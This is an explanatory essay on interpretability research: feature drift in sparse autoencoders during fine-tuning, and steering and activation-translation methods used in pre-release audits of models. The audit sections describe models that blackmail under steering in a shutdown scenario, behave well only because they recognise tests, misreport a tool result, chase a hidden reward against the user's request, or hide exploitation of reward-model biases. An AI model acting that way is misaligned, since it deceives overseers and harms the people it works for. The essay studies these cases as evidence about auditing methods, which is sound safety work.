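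The drift is still real. Similarity at layer 22 fell steadily during training in all three tasks that Chopra measured repeatedly, and the pattern was the same with smaller SAEs. But the figures don't show whether any latent changed its meaning. For the "ladder" latent above, they would be compatible with a feature that had weakened, moved or become active in different places.

To find which latents fine-tuning disrupted, Chopra pushed the original activations along the main directions of change and recorded which latents switched on or off. After training on sentence relations, a task with no code in it, 4 of the 10 disrupted latents at layer 22 were for code. This is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all latents concern code. Chopra also reports that training to refuse harmful requests disrupted three times as many latents at layer 7 as at layer 22, unlike the other tasks.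 The counts, 30 and 10, reflect only the number of unusual directions of change, because Chopra took the ten most affected latents for each direction and there were three at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table, refusal training changed latents more at layer 22, as the other tasks did.

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the final image representations of the original CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. They then applied that SAE to several fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

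| Model | Similarity to original (CKA) | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Weights averaged with the original's | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty on movement | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

An unexplained share above 1 means that the SAE did worse than a reconstruction that ignores the image. Morelli and colleagues call this the collapse of the dictionary and say that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the semantic concepts.

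The frozen SAE can't establish that second claim. If fine-tuning had rotated all the activations by 90 degrees and the classifier with them, the SAE would have failed just as badly, yet the model would have behaved the same. The first column, centred kernel alignment (CKA), rules out rotation as the whole explanation. CKA compares which images a model represents as similar to one another, and it doesn't change when all the activations rotate or scale together. It fell to 0.40, so the relations between images had changed. The model may have lost concepts, but it may also have kept them and pulled images of the same class closer together, as training a classifier is likely to do.

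The last row shows, conversely, that a good fit doesn't guarantee that the same latents are active on the same images. With a penalty on how far each representation moved, the geometry was almost perfectly preserved and the SAE's fit was almost perfect, yet a third of the active latents were different. This SAE always keeps a fixed number of latents active, so some of this change may come from latents near the cut-off swapping places.

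### Separating a stale SAE from a changed model

Chopra and Morelli and colleagues used only frozen SAEs. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, added two necessary controls. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on text that the previous generation had written, and also trained the same two models on an equal amount of real text. They then tested every generation with the original SAE, and again after fine-tuning the SAE on that generation's activations.

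The real-text models show how much change any further training causes. The adapted SAE shows how much of the error came from using an old dictionary. For illustration, suppose the reconstruction errors were these:

| | Original SAE | Adapted SAE | Cost of the old dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on model-written text | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Trained on real text | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

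A dictionary that no longer matched would account for 0.09 of the 0.10 gap, and activations that had become harder to reconstruct would account for the other 0.01.

In Pythia, the original SAE fell further behind with each generation, whatever its size or design. In Gemma, the effect varied by layer and was largest in the late layer. Adapting the SAE removed most of the gap in reconstruction, so a large rise in a frozen SAE's error, like the one in CLIP, can come mostly from the SAE itself.

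However, the adapted latents in Pythia were less useful individually. Gupte and colleagues trained probes to detect concepts from either all the latents or only the best one, two or five. After the SAE had adapted, the probes that used all the latents recovered, but those that used only a few did not. The latents still contained the information, but it was spread over more of them than before. In Gemma, the result varied with the layer and the measure.

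They explain with a linear model how reconstruction can recover when single latents do not. Suppose one latent represents "ladder" and another "fire truck", so that a ladder gives (1, 0) and a fire truck gives (0, 1). An SAE could cover the same two dimensions equally well with the latents

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

A ladder then gives (0.71, 0.71) and a fire truck gives (0.71, −0.71). The two numbers together still distinguish the pictures, and the reconstruction is identical. But z₁′ is 0.71 for both, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Keeping the old label "ladder" for z₁′ would therefore be wrong, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake.

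The argument shows only that this can happen. The spreading might also come from the way the SAE was adapted. It started from the old dictionary and had to change more for the models trained on their own text, so an SAE trained from scratch might have found more concentrated latents. These models had also deteriorated badly. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on real text, a measure of how poorly it predicts each token, was 2.13 times that of the control. Ordinary fine-tuning should usually do less damage. Gupte and colleagues also report differences from the control, so their figures exclude any drift that training on real text causes too. That drift matters most to someone who fine-tunes a model in the normal way.

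### Training that uses the features

Instead of checking afterwards, developers can try to keep features in place during training. Morelli and colleagues' remedy does this by adding two penalties to the fine-tuning of CLIP. Let Δr be the change in an image's representation, Δs the change in the strengths of the frozen SAE's latents, and W the SAE's decoder. One penalty is

‖Δr − WΔs‖²

which grows when the representation changes in ways that the SAE's latents can't account for. The other penalises latents that are active on an image now but were inactive on it in the original model. Because the number of active latents is fixed, the easiest way to avoid both penalties is to change the strengths of latents that were already active. In their illustration, the original model mistakes a fire truck for a pickup truck, and training corrects this by strengthening "ladder" and weakening "red paint".

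The method matched or beat the best existing methods on the image benchmark ImageNet and on variants of it with unusual images. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the plain penalty on movement already recovers most of the robustness to unusual images.

The second penalty discourages a latent from becoming active on training images where it had been inactive. This makes a latent such as "ladder" less likely to acquire new meanings on those images. But the penalty doesn't stop "ladder" from responding less strongly to pictures that do contain ladders, and it doesn't apply to images outside the training set. A close match with the frozen SAE isn't independent evidence that the descriptions still hold, because the training optimised for that match. Testing the latents on new pictures with and without ladders would be more informative.

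Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are difference-of-means vectors for character traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Developers can add such a vector to the activations during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards. The vector already supplies the trait, so the training data should put less pressure on the weights to produce it. Chen and colleagues found that the vectors remained informative after ordinary fine-tuning, as how far a model's activations had moved along a vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait appeared in its answers. That evidence doesn't automatically apply to models trained with the vector added, because their later layers adapted to the altered activations. If such a model scores low for flattery, that shows the training worked but doesn't establish that the vector still tracks flattery.

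*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) relies less on the directions' labels staying accurate. It records how activations on 115 neutral prompts move along seven trait directions at many points during fine-tuning, and fits a regression to predict the misalignment measured at each point from these movements. A direction can still help predict misalignment even if its name no longer fits, though the fitted relation may fail for a new kind of training data.

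Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, removes directions instead of adding them. Casademunt and colleagues chose directions they judged to represent unwanted concepts, ablated them throughout fine-tuning, and then ran the model without the ablation. On data that normally cause emergent misalignment, this cut misaligned answers roughly tenfold. This behavioural result doesn't show whether the directions still represent the same concepts once the ablation is removed. The rest of the model changed while they were ablated, so their original descriptions need to be tested again.

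*Features as Rewards* (Goodfire, 2026) used probes on a model's activations to supply the reward for reinforcement learning, in order to train an open Gemma model to correct its own factual errors. Optimising against an internal signal can make it less informative, so a better probe score alone does not show that the model has become more accurate or that the probe still works. Separately fact-checking the trained model's answers can test its accuracy, and comparing the results with the probe's scores on those answers can test the probe.

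## Audits: steering as evidence about frontier models

Before releasing a model, developers audit it by placing it in situations where it could do harm and recording what it does. When the model misbehaves, or behaves suspiciously well, the transcript often doesn't show why. Some developers therefore steer internal features of their own models and treat a change in behaviour as evidence that those features caused the original behaviour. A wrong description of a feature matters more here than in a benchmark, because it could influence the decision about whether the model is safe to release.

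### From a change in behaviour to a cause

Auditors look for a feature that is active while the model misbehaves, then amplify or suppress it. If the behaviour becomes more or less frequent, they call the feature a cause.

Suppose that subtracting a feature's direction raises the rate of harmful actions in a test from 0 to 8%, while subtracting random directions of the same length raises it to 5% on average. Only 3 percentage points are then specific to the feature, and the rest comes from disturbing the model. If the random directions had left the rate at 0%, all 8 points would be specific to that direction, but the direction might still have the wrong description. An audit therefore needs several comparisons:

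- Random directions of equal length show how much change any disturbance would cause.
- Features with similar descriptions show whether the effect belongs to one feature or to anything on the same topic.
- Several strengths, both positive and negative, show whether the effect changes steadily and whether it appears before the text becomes incoherent.
- Independent methods, such as rewriting the prompt or searching the training data, show whether the explanation holds without steering.

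Suppressing an active feature gives better evidence about whether the unmodified model relies on it than amplifying a feature does, but steering with a fixed vector can subtract too much. If a feature has a strength of 2 and steering subtracts 5, the result is −3, which may be further from the model's ordinary states than 2.

### One "desperation" feature among several

In its notes from May 2026, Anthropic used downstream connections to choose between similar features in a blackmail test. In the test, an AI assistant discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible has had an affair, which it could use to blackmail that person. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part.

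Anthropic found several features related to desperation that promoted similar tokens and were active on similar texts. Only one had downstream connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Adding the first feature's direction made the model resort to blackmail, but adding the others had no effect.

The similar features are a useful control because they show that not every feature about desperation produces blackmail. But Anthropic doesn't report rates, steering strengths or results for random directions, so it is unclear how often the steered model resorted to blackmail. Picking the right feature is also weak evidence for the method, because a random guess among five candidates would be right 20% of the time.

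Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses, so the steering may have worked by weakening that recognition rather than through desperation. Checking whether the steered model still treats the scenario as a test would help to distinguish these explanations. Even if desperation is the right description, the experiment can't explain blackmail by the unmodified model, which refused.

### Emotion vectors and preferences

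Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, reported numbers for similar steering and used more controls. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged its activations on that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

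The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. The activity of the "blissful" vector correlated with these scores at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. They then steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unmodified. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with an equal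 rival would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" steering, or 15% with "hostile".

They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors at the same relative strength. The size and sign of each effect closely followed the correlation they had measured before steering (r = 0.85). Some vectors raised the scores and others lowered them, which a general disturbance can't explain. They had chosen the vectors to include both positive and negative correlations, which tends to increase r, but observation and intervention still agreed much better than Guo and colleagues found for SAE latents.

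The added vectors were half as long as an average activation, which is a large edit. They may also have changed how the model represented each activity. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words describing spreadsheet formatting might make the task seem unpleasant, and its score would fall even if the model's preferences stayed the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors influence blackmail, flattery and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). But the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, so an active "desperate" vector during a blackmail test doesn't show that the model represents the assistant as desperate throughout. They stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

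They looked for a lasting emotional state by training a separate probe on dialogues, including some in which a character hides an emotion. On new dialogues of that kind, the probe identified the hidden emotion 76% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But the ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little emotional content, so the researchers declined to interpret it as representing a lasting state. Testing only on dialogues like the training data would have supported an interpretation that didn't hold for ordinary text.

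### Suppressing the recognition of a test

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in the pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When a team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

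This is evidence that the perfect score depended on something along that direction. Nanda and colleagues say the main difficulty is verifying that the change came from reduced awareness and not from side effects. A vector from one pair of prompts contains every difference between them, which could include the model's caution or suspicion. Steering with random directions would show the effect of a general disturbance but not of reduced caution, so steering with a separate caution vector would be a useful comparison.

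The 8% also doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, since the tests are designed to provoke misbehaviour. Even for these situations, it could be too low because steering only partly removed the problem, or too high if the subtraction overshot.

For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic built vectors at every layer from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that in three of nine alignment tests, the model mentioned being tested steadily less often as Anthropic subtracted these vectors more strongly, up to a tenth of a typical activation's length. In the other six, it had hardly ever mentioned being tested even without the subtraction. The decline is what we would expect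 if the vectors represent the model's belief that it is being tested, but the model could have stopped mentioning that suspicion without losing it.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder is meant to reveal such unspoken suspicions. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a short text. The other sees only that text and produces a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the average of

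‖h − ĥ‖²

so the text has to contain information about the activation. The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The objective doesn't reward the text for being true or even readable. To make it readable, the researchers first trained the autoencoder on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The text may therefore resemble thoughts partly because of these summaries.

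The explanations also often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they were about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. They couldn't check claims about the model's beliefs this way, so they looked for independent evidence in each case.

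| What Opus 4.6 did | What the explanations suggested | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answered an English prompt in Russian | The user's first language was Russian | Faulty training data |
| Reported 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | It had already worked out 491 | Estimated contributions of SAE features |
| Rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme before starting the line | Steering towards "mouse" |
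| Gave an even number when asked for an odd one | It knew that even numbers earned a reward | Steering from "reward" to "penalty" |

The Russian answer came from an early version of the model. The explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt reached "vodka", its most obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This strongly supports their hypothesis, because the search could have found nothing. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they caused the behaviour.

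In the tool case, the features supported the claim that the model had calculated its answer beforehand. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the wrongly reported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive. They may be right, but the feature contributions support only the claim about where 491 came from.

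For the steering experiments, the researchers edited the explanation and turned both versions back into activations. If Δ is the difference between the two, they replaced the original activation h with

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

so α is the length of the added vector relative to the activation. In the rhyme experiment, "rabbit" disappeared once α reached 0.5, another large edit, but steering produced the intended result only about half of the time. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

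The reward experiment had better controls. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Without the code, it always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. Steering from "reward" to "penalty" at a single token of the code produced more odd numbers than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit to the explanation did not involve odd numbers, so the vector probably didn't promote them directly.

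Steering might still have erased the information about the reward instead of reversing it, since the model gives odd numbers anyway when no reward is mentioned. The reverse experiment, steering from "penalty" to "reward" on a prompt that penalises even numbers, would distinguish these possibilities. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

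### Measuring unspoken awareness

To look for evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations at 50 random tokens of each response into written explanations. They counted a transcript as aware if any explanation indicated a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 evaluations in which the model never mentioned being tested. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, the figure was 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for ordinary conversations.

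These percentages aren't the model's confidence that it is being tested, as the researchers acknowledge. If explanations were independent and only 0.6% of them indicated a test, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26

or the same 26%. Some explanations also mention a benchmark's format by name. Recognising a familiar kind of coding problem is not quite the same as believing that someone is evaluating the answer.

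The researchers therefore tested whether the measure changes when awareness should change. Adding the vector for evaluation awareness raised the measure in all six evaluations, and subtracting the vector lowered it. But if the activations they translated still contained the added vector, this shows little more than that the autoencoder can translate that vector. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic avoids this problem. In eleven evaluations, measured awareness was equal or lower with the rewritten prompts, though several differences were within the noise.

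The method also missed awareness on the blackmail test, where it detected less than the model expressed in writing. Even at tokens next to a written suspicion, the explanations did not mention suspicion. A failure to detect awareness is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Researchers can better test an audit method on a model whose hidden motive they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide this. AI agents with the autoencoder could discover this motive without the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help.

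This shows that the autoencoder can help an auditor find a true cause. However, its text-writing half started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the invented study and may have added that information itself. Giving it activations from a model that never saw the documents would be a useful control. If the text still mentioned the study, the information could not have come from the activation. The layer also mattered, since text from autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not that they were biases of reward models.

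### A cause in a test and its frequency in use

With good controls, steering can show that a feature affects a behaviour under the conditions of the test. How often it causes that behaviour in ordinary use is a separate question. The rate at which a feature leads to a behaviour is the product of three quantities:

- how often a suitable situation arises;
- how often the feature reaches the required strength in that situation;
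- how often the behaviour then follows.

Amplifying a feature estimates only how often the behaviour follows once the feature is strong, and it does so in an artificial state. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 resembles the blackmail test, and blackmail follows half of the time once "desperation" is strong enough. If the feature gets that strong in 1% of these conversations, it leads to blackmail in one conversation in 2 million. If it gets that strong in half of them, the rate is one in 40,000. The steering result would be the same in both cases.

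Developers can estimate how strongly a feature activates in ordinary use by recording its activity in real conversations. That still wouldn't show what caused a particular action, because several features may be active at once and any one of them might have been enough to cause it. The researchers knew the altered Haiku 3.5's motive because they had trained it into the model, but a production model's motive isn't known in advance, so they would have nothing to compare their findings with.

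### Usefulness and correctness

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues explained why the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing a complete account of how networks work. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks, starting with the simplest method that might work. They consider complete reverse-engineering one bet among several. The obstacles they list include self-repair, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret, and the persistent errors of SAEs. Their main example of useful work based on partial understanding is the steering of Sonnet 4.5.

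Anthropic's team has made a similar shift over the past year, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another is the growing number of real incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating an incident requires finding the cause of one past action, which is harder than testing whether a vector changes behaviour.

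*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that researchers stop selecting for understanding when they judge methods by task results. It criticizes natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and because the explanation may describe reasoning that never took place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that planning research around its expected impact leads researchers away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

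The objection is right that success on a task doesn't show that an explanation is correct, but this matters more for some tasks than for others. A vector with an inaccurate name might still make a safety test informative again, because the test only requires the steered model to act as it would in ordinary use. But developers need an accurate description of the vector to identify the cause of an incident.

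Nanda and colleagues answer that a task can test an explanation if it involves a prediction that could fail. One of their examples is finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. The search for faulty training data behind the Russian answers was such a test. The rise from 0 to 8% in Sonnet 4.5 is weaker evidence for an explanation, because reduced awareness, reduced caution or a general disturbance could each have caused it.
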